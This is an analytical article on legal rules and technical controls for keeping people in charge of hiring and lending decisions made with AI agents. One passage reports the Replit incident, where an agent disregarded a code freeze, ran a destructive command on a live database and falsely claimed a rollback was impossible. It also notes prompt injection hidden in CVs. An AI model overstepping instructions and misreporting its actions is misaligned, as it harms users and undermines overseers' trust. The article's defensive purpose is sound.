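The employer must give notice before it uses a covered tool, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the outcome is adverse, the employer must, within 30 days of the decision, describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language and explain how to get more information, correct inaccurate data and ask for human review.

Under the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, an employer could, for example, describe its use of an automated score by telling an unsuccessful candidate that it gave the score the same weight as the interviewers' scores. The employer would also have to give specific reasons, and citing only its "internal standards or policies" would not be enough. If it relied on an inference, such as a guess about someone's social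 background from their address and work history, it would have to identify the inference and the data behind it.

If a candidate asks for more information, the employer must provide it within 15 days. If the candidate asks for a human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. An employer that uses all the time available could send the disclosure on day 30 and, if candidate 212 replies at once, finish the review on day 75. The 20 interviews would probably be over by then, and somebody else might have started the job. The loan applicant is better off, because a lender that reverses its decision after 75 days can still make the loan.

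The bill's definition of *meaningful human review* requires the reviewer to have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, be trained for the task, and consider the relevant primary evidence available. The reviewer may not "default to the system output", and must have enough information to understand the tool's purpose, its material limitations, the kinds of data it used and the main factors behind its output. For candidate 212, the primary evidence would be the CV and application, so a reviewer who read only the agent's three-line summary would not have met the standard.

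The adopted rules go further and say that AI "may not assist" in the review, Staney reports. If the agent that rejected candidate 212 also prepared the reviewer's file, its summary could repeat any mistake it made in reading the CV. The law firm Seyfarth describes the August draft as asking, where feasible, for a reviewer who was independent of the original decision-maker, not that person's subordinate, and able to work without help from automated decision-making technology.

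The scope of the bar depends on its exact wording. If it covers only automated decision-making technology as the bill defines it, the reviewer could perhaps still use a tool that only summarises, since such a tool would fall outside the definition. If it covers AI generally, the reviewer has to read the CV without AI. The second reading protects the candidate better, for the reason just given, and takes very little of the employer's time when only a few people ask for a review. If five of the 380 do, and each review takes half an hour, the employer spends two and a half hours on them, far less than it would take to read every application at the start.

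The largest limit on the right is in the bill itself, which grants review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The adopted rules specify when a company can decline a request, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The August draft included a presumption that review was due after severe and irreversible denials of basic human needs, as MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* explains. One unsuccessful job application would be hard to fit into that category. An employer with 10,000 applicants and several hundred requests has a better argument for refusing than one with five.

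PYMNTS reports that the rules expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, which the August definition of financial services had not mentioned. An agent that decides how to treat a borrower who is behind on payments may therefore trigger the same duties as one that refuses a loan application.

### Objections from industry

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, criticised the presumption of influence in its comments on an interim draft from October. One condition for the presumption in that draft was that the outcome agreed with the software's output. Writing for the Chamber, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this condition confused correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as an accurate tool would trigger the presumption, so in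 the Chamber's view the rule penalised accuracy and weakened the incentive to review at all.

If the agent ranks candidate 212 low and a manager who read the CV also rejects the candidate, it is impossible to tell from their agreement whether the ranking mattered. That uncertainty is a reason to presume that it did unless the employer shows otherwise. The manager knows what they read and can write it down, while the candidate has no way of finding out. Laws commonly require the better-informed party to provide evidence, and an employer whose managers do read the files would mostly just have to keep records.

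In the wording Staney quotes, the adopted rules base the presumption on whether the employer reviewed the output and do not mention agreement. They list disagreement as one kind of evidence that can rebut the presumption. This answers the Chamber's logical complaint but hardly helps its members, since a score now counts once the manager has seen it, whether or not the manager followed it. It also creates a slightly odd incentive to depart from the tool occasionally just to have disagreements on record. The other items on the list limit this incentive, because a manager who overrules the agent at random has still not analysed anything.

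Crenshaw also asked the state to exempt tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as eligibility thresholds, arguing that these tools exercise no discretion. The ICO takes a similar view of yes-or-no filters. The interim draft partly met Crenshaw's request by accepting consistently applied hard cut-offs as grounds for rebuttal. The no-discretion argument is weak for a rule that rejects anyone the agent scores below 70, because the agent still evaluates each person to produce the score, even though the cut-off is fixed.

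The Chamber also thought that naming every source of personal data was unworkable and that the human review rule was more prescriptive than the bill. It objected to giving applicants their final scores and asked for at least 12 months to comply. The attorney general had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw noted that this would not bind later decisions. At the public hearing on 26 October, groups from technology, banking and other industries said the rules conflicted with existing laws and objected to the short timetable, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Consumer organisations, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), asked for stronger rules.

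### Enforcement and the xAI lawsuit

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law. Candidate 212 can complain but cannot sue under it, though existing rights under discrimination law remain. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be cured, the company gets 60 days to cure it, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. The bill gives the Department of Law $46,190 for the 2026–27 financial year, which assumes the work needs another two-fifths of a full-time post. With that budget, the office can hardly check how managers across the state review candidates and will have to rely on complaints and a few chosen cases.

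Colorado may not be able to bring enforcement cases for the moment. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued over the earlier act in April 2026, and the US Department of Justice also filed a complaint. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to the compliance firm KPA, which considers that the new bill has superseded the case's immediate practical effect by replacing the act. By contrast, Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, described enforcement as still suspended in October. In December, Staney reported that the order remains in force until two weeks after the judge rules.

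The later accounts are the safer guide to whether the attorney general can enforce the law now. Employers still have reason to follow it, because its duties remain in the statute while enforcement is paused. If the order lapses, an employer that kept no evidence of how its managers made decisions in January 2027 will be unable to create it afterwards.

### Why oversight under the EU AI Act is different

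The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) classifies software that filters job applications, evaluates candidates or assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and it requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The Act is often described as requiring a "human in the loop" for hiring and credit. An amendment passed in 2026 postponed the duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027.

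Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mainly a rule about design. The supplier must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Before selling the system, the supplier must document that the design meets the requirements. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer is responsible for how it arranges that oversight.

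None of this requires the overseer to decide each case. The employer could appoint a trained recruiter who watches the agent's rejection rates, examines a sample of 20 rejections every week, and can reverse any of them or switch the agent off. That might well be effective oversight, and it could reveal a fault that no manager would notice by reading individual files, such as a tendency to reject everyone with a foreign degree. But the agent would still have rejected most of the 380 candidates without anyone considering them.

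The Act requires human confirmation in individual cases for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act does not extend this rule to hiring or credit. Article 86 instead gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

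An employer must still satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies alongside the AI Act. The recruiter who samples 20 rejections may meet the AI Act's oversight duty, but the remaining rejections would be solely automated decisions and would need an exception under Article 22. Conversely, a manager who reads every file and makes each decision themselves may satisfy Article 22, but the employer could still fail the oversight duty if nobody monitors whether the agent's notes are systematically wrong.

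### US federal credit law: reasons without a person

Federal law has long required American lenders to explain credit refusals, but it has never required a person to make the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. A statement that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards or did not reach the required score is not specific enough. An AI agent may refuse the loan and write the notice without a person seeing either.

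Telling applicants why they were refused credit can expose some of the mistakes that a human review is meant to catch. An applicant who learns that the lender refused because of a missed payment can check whether the payment was really missed. A person who merely confirmed the refusal might never notice the error. But the right to reasons helps only if the applicant recognises the mistake, and federal credit law gives no general right to have a person reconsider the case.

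In Colorado, a lender that sends the federal notice need not send a separate state notice if the federal one also contains what the state requires, including the software's role in the decision. The applicant can then ask for a human review, where commercially reasonable. Federal law alone would entitle the applicant only to the reasons for the automated refusal.

| Law | What triggers it | What a person must do, and who must show it | Date |
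|---|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive | Restricting, suspending or ending a platform worker's account or contract | Take the decision; the platform gives written reasons, with no special rule on proving who decided | National laws due 2 December 2026 |
| California SB 1120 | Denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity | A qualified clinician decides on the patient's own record; regulators can inspect the insurer's software | In force since January 2025 |
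| California SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal at work | Make or confirm the decision | Signed 30 September 2026 |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Automated processing in a creditworthiness assessment | Review on request; the lender must explain the assessment | Applies from 20 November 2026 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Intervene on request; the organisation must demonstrate compliance | Passed June 2025, now in force |
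| California privacy rules | Technology that substantially replaces human decision-making | Hear an appeal, unless the business offers an opt-out or an exception applies | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Software that materially influences a consequential decision | Review on request if commercially reasonable; the deployer must rebut the presumption of influence | 1 January 2027, with enforcement reported on hold |
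| EU AI Act | High-risk systems, including hiring and credit | Oversee the system, not decide each case; the supplier documents the design and the deployer assigns the overseers | 2 December 2027 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusal of credit | Nothing; the lender must give specific reasons | In force |

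## Turning the prohibition into a list of reserved actions

The law may allow an employer in London or Denver to let its agent reject applicants, as long as it offers them a review afterwards, but the employer's contract for the AI model may be stricter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict what their customers may automate in hiring and lending, and OpenAI and Anthropic reserve the right to cut off a customer that breaks their rules.

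### What the AI companies require

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The areas include employment, credit, housing and insurance. A late 2025 version used "decisions" instead of "actions". The new wording suits agents better because it covers transactions, submissions and "other steps" that materially affect someone. An agent that sets candidate 212 to "rejected" has taken a step that affects the candidate, even if the employer argues that the agent decided nothing.

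Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a qualified person "must meaningfully review" the model's recommendation, with authority to change it, before anyone uses it to implement a decision. That person must have the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field. The customer must also tell the affected person that AI was involved. In employment, the requirement covers screening and ranking candidates as well as rejecting them. In credit, it covers approvals, refusals, interest rates, reduced limits and the credit score itself. This version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*, a page that tracks changes to such terms. It does not have the limit set out in Anthropic's 2025 *Usage policy update*, which confined the rules to consumer-facing uses and so arguably left out an employer's internal ranking tool.

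Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the narrowest. It forbids automated decisions that have a "material detrimental impact on individual rights" in areas such as employment and finance, unless there is human supervision. Approvals therefore fall outside it. Rejections of job applicants seem to be covered, because naming employment as an example would be pointless if an employer could exempt them by arguing that nobody has a right to the job.

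All three companies place the duty on the customer. Anthropic adds that customers are responsible for whatever their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. Anthropic monitors how its models are used but can't easily tell whether a manager at another company opened a CV. Candidate 212 is not a party to the contract and would ordinarily have no claim under it.

The contracts are vague about the review itself. OpenAI does not define "human review", or the "human involvement" mentioned in its older product guidance, *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025). Google does not define "human supervision", which could mean only watching the agent's overall rejection rate. Anthropic's policy comes closest to the regulators' tests, but it does not specify whether the reviewer must open the CV or may approve 380 recommendations in a batch.

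A recruiter with a personal ChatGPT account faces a much stricter rule. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, forbid using output about a person to make credit, employment or other important decisions about them, even if a human reviews it. A recruiter who pastes in 400 CVs and relies on the output to choose candidates breaks these terms even after reading every CV. Business customers have separate terms.

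### From a decision to a list of actions

An engineer can't configure software to enforce "meaningful review". The employer first has to work out which of the agent's actions could lead to someone being refused. The employer can do this in five steps.

The first step is to list the decisions, including the early ones. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), part of the UK regulator's draft guidance on automated decision-making, warns that an organisation that misidentifies the decision is more likely to be wrong about whether a person was involved at the right point. An employer that lists only "whom to hire" will overlook the choice of whom to interview. Anthropic's list of employment and credit uses is a decent checklist, whichever model the employer buys.

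Next, for each decision, it lists the outcomes that could leave someone worse off. A lender can decline a loan, but it can also offer a smaller one, charge more, or lower the limit on an existing card. The longest step comes next, listing every action that could cause each outcome, including actions by other software that the agent sets off.

| Decision | Outcome | Actions that can bring it about |
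|---|---|---|
| Whom to interview | No interview | Setting the status to "rejected" or "archived"; sending a rejection email; leaving someone off the manager's list; giving the last place to somebody else |
| Whether an application is complete | The application lapses | Requesting a document by a deadline; marking the application "withdrawn" |
| Whether to lend | No loan | Setting the status to "declined"; passing a score to a program that declines everyone below a threshold |
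| On what terms to lend | A smaller or dearer loan | Editing the amount or the rate; choosing which product to offer |
| Whether to keep an existing credit line | A lower limit or a closed account | Changing the limit; flagging the account to a program that freezes it |

The fourth step is to define the rule by the outcome. "The agent may not use the rejection tool" is easy to check but covers only one entry in the table. An agent that can edit records could still archive candidate 212, with the same result. A better rule would be "No application may reach a state in which the candidate can no longer get an interview, unless a named person has decided on that application." But software can recognise a tool's name much more easily than it can recognise such a state. The employer therefore needs both the table, which lists what the engineer should block today, and the rule, which the employer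 can use to notice that the table is incomplete.

Finally, the employer forbids the agent to use any tool that nobody has classified. Suppose the supplier of the applicant database adds a "close all remaining" function. If the employer has only listed forbidden tools, the agent can use the function the same day, whereas a list of permitted tools keeps it unavailable until someone has decided what it does to applicants. Staff will complain about the delays. A tool that runs any database command, or that operates a web browser, is harder to classify because it can produce every outcome in the table. The employer can withhold such a tool or have separate software check each command.

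Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* proposes a similar exercise for agents in general, sorting actions by impact and reversibility. Low-risk actions run on their own, medium-risk ones run while notifying an operator, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for approval. The middle tier doesn't work for reserved decisions, because the action goes ahead without approval. Reversibility can also be misleading. A clerk can change "rejected" back to "received" in a second, but if the 20 interviews have already taken place, the correction doesn't help the candidate.

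Some filtering can stay off the list of reserved actions. Anthropic exempts fixed rules that leave the model no judgement to make about the individual, and the ICO treats yes-or-no screening questions the same way.

### Refusals that nobody records

The hardest entries to find are those where an applicant loses and no record shows that anyone refused them.

A ranking amounts to an automated decision whenever the reader stops partway down the list. The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* describes an employer whose tool scores candidates for "fit". The tool emails a rejection to everyone below a pass mark and ranks the rest. Managers interview the highest scorers, and one manager rejects the others by hand without considering every application. The ICO counts both groups of rejections as automated decisions, although a person carried out the second. This applies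 the reasoning of the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores within a single company.

The practice seems to be common. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low scorers' results or answers. It also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals in which 37 percent reported automating rejections entirely. Zinc, a background-checking company, ran the survey, so the exact percentage deserves some caution.

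Filters work much like rankings, but the people they remove are even less visible. A manager asks the agent for "everyone with relevant experience", and the agent decides what "relevant" means and returns 90 names. Nobody has rejected the other 310 candidates, who are still marked "received", but the manager will not search again. The inventory should therefore treat a search over applicants as a possible refusal whenever the search terms need interpretation, and require the agent to show how many people it left out and why.

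Deadlines are easier to leave off the list because they look like administration. Suppose the agent writes to candidate 212 on a Friday evening, asking for a certificate by Monday, and the message goes to a spam folder. On Tuesday a routine closes all incomplete applications, and the database records that the candidate withdrew. The routine applied a fixed rule, but the application counted as incomplete because the agent had judged that the certificate was missing. The agent may have overlooked the certificate on page three of the CV.

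If nobody answers an approval request by its deadline, AWS recommends passing it to a second reviewer or falling back to a "safe default", so that the agent does not wait forever. For a payment, the safe default is usually not to pay. An interview invitation has no safe default, because withholding it until the places are gone rejects the candidate. The employer therefore needs a second reviewer, and a rule against filling the last places while proposals are still waiting for review. A lender can more easily hold an application open and tell the applicant about the delay.

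Summaries are the most difficult case. An agent might write "two-year gap in employment" and omit the candidate's explanation that a parent was dying. If the manager then rejects the candidate because of the gap, every log would record a human decision, which in a sense it was. The contracts and guidance are little help here. Anthropic exempts internal summaries that are not themselves the recommendation, and the ICO's draft lists meeting summaries as usually outside the rules. A CV summary matters far more to the person it describes, but neither text treats it differently from other summaries.

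Following AWS's advice on what to show a reviewer would make this worse in hiring. AWS recommends that the request contain the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and a history of the agent's actions, so that the reviewer "can decide quickly". The list omits the applicant's documents, and the agent's reasoning supports only one side. For a reserved decision, the CV should come first. The summary can stay if it has the same fields for every candidate and cites the passage behind each entry, so that the manager can at least notice when something is missing.

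### What it costs to read 400 applications

A recruiter who reads only the agent's top 20 of 400 applications, at a brisk three minutes each, finishes in an hour and rejects the other 380 without reading them. Reading all 400 at the same pace takes 20 hours, or half a working week.

Having a person read every application is the only remedy that clearly satisfies a rule that a person decides on each applicant. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* similarly says that an employer relying on human involvement must apply it to all candidates at a given stage. Reading every application does not guarantee independent judgment, because a recruiter who knows that the agent ranked candidate 212 in 287th place may read the CV looking for the reason. Employers can legitimately reduce the reading time with yes-or-no questions. If 100 applicants answer that they lack a licence the job requires, 300 files remain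 and take 15 hours to read.

Reading a random sample of the applicants below the cut takes much less time: 40 of the 380 takes two hours. If 10 of the 380 deserved an interview, a sample of 40 would contain about one of them on average, and would have roughly a one-in-three chance of containing none. If the recruiter finds nobody suitable in the sample, there could still be as many as about 25 suitable people among the 380, at 95 percent confidence. Finding nobody is therefore only weak evidence that the agent's ranking was fair in that round. The employer can get stronger evidence by combining samples from many vacancies.

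However many vacancies the employer samples, the method does nothing for the 340 candidates whose applications the recruiter did not read. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) rejects ad hoc spot checks because the unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement. That text is not final. The ICO's consultation (2026) closed on 29 May, and on 13 November the contents list of the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. But the same objection applies under any rule that reserves each decision for a person, because sampling tests the agent and does not fulfil an employer's promise that a person will decide on each candidate.

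A third remedy is to give the recruiter evidence without scores. The agent extracts the same facts from each CV, links each fact to its source, and presents the candidates in random order, since any other order might work as a ranking. If the recruiter spends one minute on each set of notes, 400 candidates take six hours and 40 minutes. Reading the full CVs of the 100 strongest adds five hours, making 11 hours and 40 minutes in total. The recruiter has then formed a view of every candidate without a recommendation to follow. However, the other 300 candidates still depend on the agent's notes being accurate and complete. The recruiter could spend one more hour reading 20 of their CVs in full to estimate roughly how often the notes are wrong or incomplete.

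Removing the scores also loses information. The lending prototype *CredWise* presents its prediction, the explanation for it and the relevant lending policy as separate evidence, and leaves the decision to a reviewer, who still sees the predicted risk. In a test on 56,311 loans from 2018, of which about 16 percent defaulted, the model classified 65 percent of borrowers correctly. Its published results imply that it flagged roughly 39 percent of borrowers as likely defaulters, and that about three-quarters of them repaid. Flagged borrowers still defaulted more often than the average borrower, so the flag is informative, but a reviewer who refused everyone flagged would mostly turn away people who would have repaid. The test covered only people who had received loans, so the figures may differ for applicants in general.

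A lender could show the reviewer the evidence first and the score only after the reviewer has recorded a provisional view. If the employer with 400 applications can't spare 20 hours, the unscored notes seem the best compromise. But if it has told candidates that a person reads every application, it has to spend the 20 hours or stop saying so.

### Automating approvals and reserving refusals

A lender that follows the pattern of California's SB 1120 lets the agent approve applications but reserves every denial for a person. Suppose a loan officer needs 15 minutes per application, or 250 hours for 1,000. If the agent approves the 700 straightforward ones, the officer reviews the other 300 in 75 hours. This saves 175 hours, and a person still considers everyone the lender might refuse. Most successful applicants get their money sooner and would have little reason to object.

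Google's policy lets an agent make favourable decisions without human review, since it restricts only detrimental ones. Anthropic's policy allows this in a few areas. A person does not have to review a recommendation to pay an insurance claim, approve care that a clinician has ordered, or grant a public benefit, if the result is wholly favourable. A reduced amount or an approval with conditions does not qualify. Hiring and credit are not among the exceptions, so a lender that builds its agent on Anthropic's models needs a qualified person to review approvals as well as denials.

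There are good reasons to leave credit out. Approving a loan can harm a borrower who can't afford it. In another example from its draft guidance, the ICO describes a bank whose software decides in real time whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, weighing risk against marketing potential. A customer may welcome the offer and later regret it. Customers who get no offer don't reach a human reviewer, because a missing offer doesn't look like a refusal.

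The loan officer knows that the agent would not approve any file in the queue of possible refusals, so hiding the score doesn't keep the officer from knowing the agent's assessment before reading a file. The lender could mix in 50 unmarked files that the agent would have approved, which would take another 12.5 hours to review. The officer could then no longer assume that every file had a problem, and the lender would learn how often the officer refuses people whom the agent would have accepted.

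Despite these problems, the design is defensible for a lender with enough money for every applicant who qualifies, because approving one doesn't reduce another's chances. It fails when places are limited, even if the agent fills only some of them. Suppose the employer's agent invites 15 people who look outstanding and may not reject anyone. Five places remain for the other 385 candidates, and a person must read all 385 files before refusing anyone, which takes 19 hours and 15 minutes. The agent has saved the employer 45 minutes of reading but has allocated three-quarters of the interviews.

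The person who reads those 385 files can't fix this. If candidate 212 is better than the agent's fifteenth choice but only sixth best among those who remain, the candidate gets no interview, and the person who sends the rejection never compared the two. A lender with a fixed sum to lend each quarter has the same problem once the agent's approvals have used up the money. In both cases, the rule has to reserve invitations and approvals for humans, as well as refusals.

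## Enforcing the reservation when the agent can call tools

The employer's list of reserved actions covers invitations as well as rejections, because there are only 20 places and each invitation leaves one fewer for the other applicants. The employer can enforce the list through the model's instructions, the choice of tools, the agent's credentials, a policy engine between the agent and its tools, or the database that holds the applications. A rule placed later in that sequence depends on fewer other parts of the system working correctly.

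### From a line in the prompt to a check in the database

A line in the system prompt ("Never reject a candidate yourself") is easy to add but doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey it. The model reads it together with 400 CVs, any of which might contain a *prompt injection*, meaning text that the model takes for an instruction. Even if experiments show that agents rarely break such a rule, some violations will occur over thousands of applications. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* describe a case from July 2025 in which a user of the coding platform Replit had repeatedly told an agent to freeze the code. On the ninth day of the project, the agent ran a destructive command on the live database and deleted records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then falsely reported that a rollback was impossible. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still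 had credentials that let it change the database.

The rule is still worth including in the agent's instructions, because an agent that has it will usually propose a rejection and wait for a human to decide, which avoids a series of blocked calls.

Withholding the tool for changing a status is firmer, because nothing in a CV can make the agent use a tool it doesn't have. OWASP, a community that publishes guidance on software security, uses the term "excessive agency" for agents that can do more than their work requires. OWASP (2026) ranks the problem third among the risks to applications built on language models, up from sixth. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends giving an agent only the tools and tool functions it needs. The employer could replace a general "edit record" tool, which can write to every field, with one tool that adds notes and another that proposes decisions. *Agent tool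 governance* describes a beta feature from the code-hosting company GitLab that lets an administrator set a tool to "Always Deny", which hides it from the agent. Withholding a tool protects the status field only if no other tool can write to it.

Restricting the agent's credentials removes that dependence on the list of tools. The employer can give the agent a database account that can read applications and write notes but cannot change the status field. The database then blocks any status change, whichever tool the agent uses. This works as long as the agent cannot reach a more powerful account. In the Replit case, one credential opened both the test database and the live one. The account's permissions also cannot depend on whether the manager has approved a particular change, so other software has to carry out even approved rejections. In hiring, this is a minor drawback.

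A *policy engine* is software outside the model that checks each tool call against written rules and allows or blocks it. The rules can depend on the details of the call, as in an AWS sample rule that lets one agent issue refunds only below $500. AWS's engine has been generally available since 3 March 2026, according to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The engine blocks every call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that permits it.

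Such a check is fast. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) measured a median time of 53 milliseconds for a similar system. The system checks, among other things, that the agent's credential is active and covers this type of action, that a policy exists for the action, and that the call stays within the policy's limits. It blocks the call if any check fails. The specification also provides for referring a call to a person, as a reserved decision requires, but the reference software did not yet implement this.

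The engine's guarantee covers only calls that pass through it. AWS describes its enforcement as covering all tool traffic routed through the gateway, so the employer has to make sure the agent has no other connection to the applicant database. AWS's *Temporal policies* also describes a log-only mode, in which the engine records what it would have decided without blocking anything. This mode is useful for a trial week, but the employer then has to switch enforcement on to stop violations.

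Until recently, a requirement for prior approval was awkward to express. Cedar, the language AWS customers use to write these rules, considers one request at a time and cannot describe a sequence of actions (InfoQ, 2026). A newer language, Dogwood, adds conditions on earlier events. In an AWS example, an agent may sell shares only if a matching approval occurred within the previous hour.

An employer could write the same rule for rejections but would have to ensure that only a manager's account can produce the approval. According to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, these conditions refer to earlier events in the same session, so if a manager approves Monday's proposals on Tuesday, the approval may need a record that outlasts the session. The employer would also need another condition to stop one approval from covering several rejections.

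The strongest of these controls is a check in the database that blocks any change of status to "rejected" unless a valid approval for that change is on record. The check applies whether the request comes from the agent, an import script, or a "close all remaining" function that the supplier recently added. It depends only on the database and the approval records being sound.

Many employers rent their applicant software and cannot add checks to its database. Their best substitute is a small program that holds the only credential able to change an applicant's status and runs the same check before each change. The guarantee then depends on how well the employer controls that credential, including any copies that other software or staff may hold.

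### The property and the check

Wherever the check runs, it should prevent a record from becoming "rejected" or "declined" unless an authenticated, authorised person has approved that action for that record, based on the evidence shown to them. It should also confirm that the approval has not expired or already been used.

Each condition prevents a different problem. Authentication rules out approvals from a shared account that anyone in the office might use, and authorisation rules out approvals from a colleague with no say over the vacancy. The approval names the record and the action, so the manager's approval for candidate 87 cannot be used for candidate 212. The evidence condition covers documents that arrive late. An expiry time stops an approval from taking effect a month later, when the manager may have changed jobs. If a review reinstates candidate 212, single use prevents the old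 approval from being used to reject the same person again.

In the pseudo-code below, a *hash* is a short fingerprint that software computes from a set of documents. If anyone alters or adds a document, the fingerprint changes.

```
RESERVED = {"rejected", "declined", "archived", "interview"}

to change application A to new_status, citing approval P:

    begin transaction
    lock A and P

    if new_status is in RESERVED:
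        refuse unless P exists and P.decision = "approve"
        refuse unless P.person signed in personally
        refuse unless P.person may decide on A's vacancy
        refuse unless P.application = A and P.action = new_status
        refuse unless P.evidence_hash = hash(A's documents now)
        refuse unless now < P.expires_at
        refuse unless P.used_at is empty
        set P.used_at = now

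    set A.status = new_status
    write the change and P to the log
    commit transaction
```

A *transaction* is a group of changes that the database makes together or not at all, so the candidate's status does not change if the log entry fails. The lock prevents two requests from using the same approval at the same moment. The agent must not have permission to write approvals. Only the application where the manager signs in and decides may write them.

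Suppose the employer applies approved changes every evening at six. At two o'clock the manager opens the file of candidate 87, reads the CV and approves the rejection. The approval application stores the manager's identity, the candidate, the action, the hash of the documents and an expiry time 24 hours later. At six, the request to change the status arrives with this approval. Every condition holds, so the database sets the status to "rejected" and marks the approval as used. The letter goes out only after both updates.

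The manager also approves the rejection of candidate 212 that afternoon, mainly because a certificate is missing. At four o'clock the candidate sends the certificate and the agent files it. At six the hash no longer matches, so the database blocks the change. Candidate 212 stays at "received", and the application returns to the manager with the certificate included. Neither the agent nor the manager made a mistake. The facts changed between the approval and the action, which is why the UT Austin slides tell students to repeat the checks immediately before execution.

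This check is so strict that a candidate who uploads a corrected phone number invalidates the approval, and the manager has to review the application again. The employer could compute the hash from the CV and certificates alone, but someone would then have to decide which documents can affect a decision. Approvals in the lecture's pseudo-code expire after 15 minutes, which suits someone publishing grades better than a manager who works through files all afternoon.

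### Tying the approval to the evidence

A hash can show that the documents have changed since the approval, but it can't show anyone what the manager looked at. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose keeping a frozen copy. They point out that a log entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't identify what Alice approved. In their design, a ledger that software can extend but not rewrite stores each decision together with the evidence on the reviewer's screen, the reviewer's identity and the version of the rules in force. A program called the adapter holds the only credential for the final action, such as publishing an article or, in the employer's case, changing a status. The adapter acts only if four conditions hold:

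1. The workflow passed through an approval step of the required kind on its way to the action.
2. The reviewer decided under the same version of the rules, and the same state of the ledger, that the workflow fixed at its start.
3. The item about to take effect is identical to the one the reviewer approved, including any edits the reviewer made.
4. If the software reused an earlier decision or applied an automation rule instead of asking someone, it met the conditions for doing so.

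The employer would have to switch off reuse and automation, the options behind the fourth condition, because both let a case go through without a person considering it. These shortcuts can also go wrong. The team replayed 271,035 recorded cases of code review, translation and writing assistance to see what the shortcuts would have done. For translations, reuse and one automation rule together would have skipped 25 percent of the reviews, and in about 42 percent of the skipped cases a person had decided differently. For code, the shortcuts would have skipped 8.5 percent, with about 1 percent disagreement. Even if shortcuts were that accurate in hiring, using them would break a promise that a person decides on every candidate.

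The evidence for the adapter's checks is narrower. The check for missing approval steps made no errors on 999 artificial workflow plans, some of which had a missing, wrong or incomplete step. The replay reproduced the recorded hash in all 252,386 cases with a stored result. These tests show that the algorithm catches the faults it was designed for and that software can reconstruct the stored results. They did not involve a live system, and the recorded cases contained no proof of the reviewers' credentials. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave each deployment to determine whether the company can keep the credential away from its agents. They note that coding agents often run commands with access to the user's own credentials.

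Under Colorado's rules, an employer may have to prove that a manager reviewed more than a score. The frozen copy would help by showing which documents the manager had on screen for candidate 212, though it would not prove that the manager read them.

If the approvals and applications are in one database, a single transaction can use up the approval and change the application's status. Rented applicant software can't take part in that transaction, so the adapter might record an approval and then fail to reach the supplier's system. In *Guarded Commits*, the adapter retries with an identifier derived from the approval, which avoids a duplicate action only if the receiving system recognises the identifier.

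### What the reviewer sees

GitLab also has an "Always Ask" setting for tools, which pauses the agent and shows the user a card with the tool's name, a description of the action, and buttons to approve or reject it. For candidate 212, the card would show the manager that the agent was about to change the candidate's status to "rejected", but would give no basis for judging whether to approve the change.

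*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the approval screen affects people's decisions. In the study, 80 volunteers each approved or refused 12 requests from an agent that worked on email, documents or purchasing. Half the requests would have broken a limit the user had set, in some cases only because of something the agent had done several steps earlier. Each of four groups of 20 volunteers saw a different screen.

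| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limit and a log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

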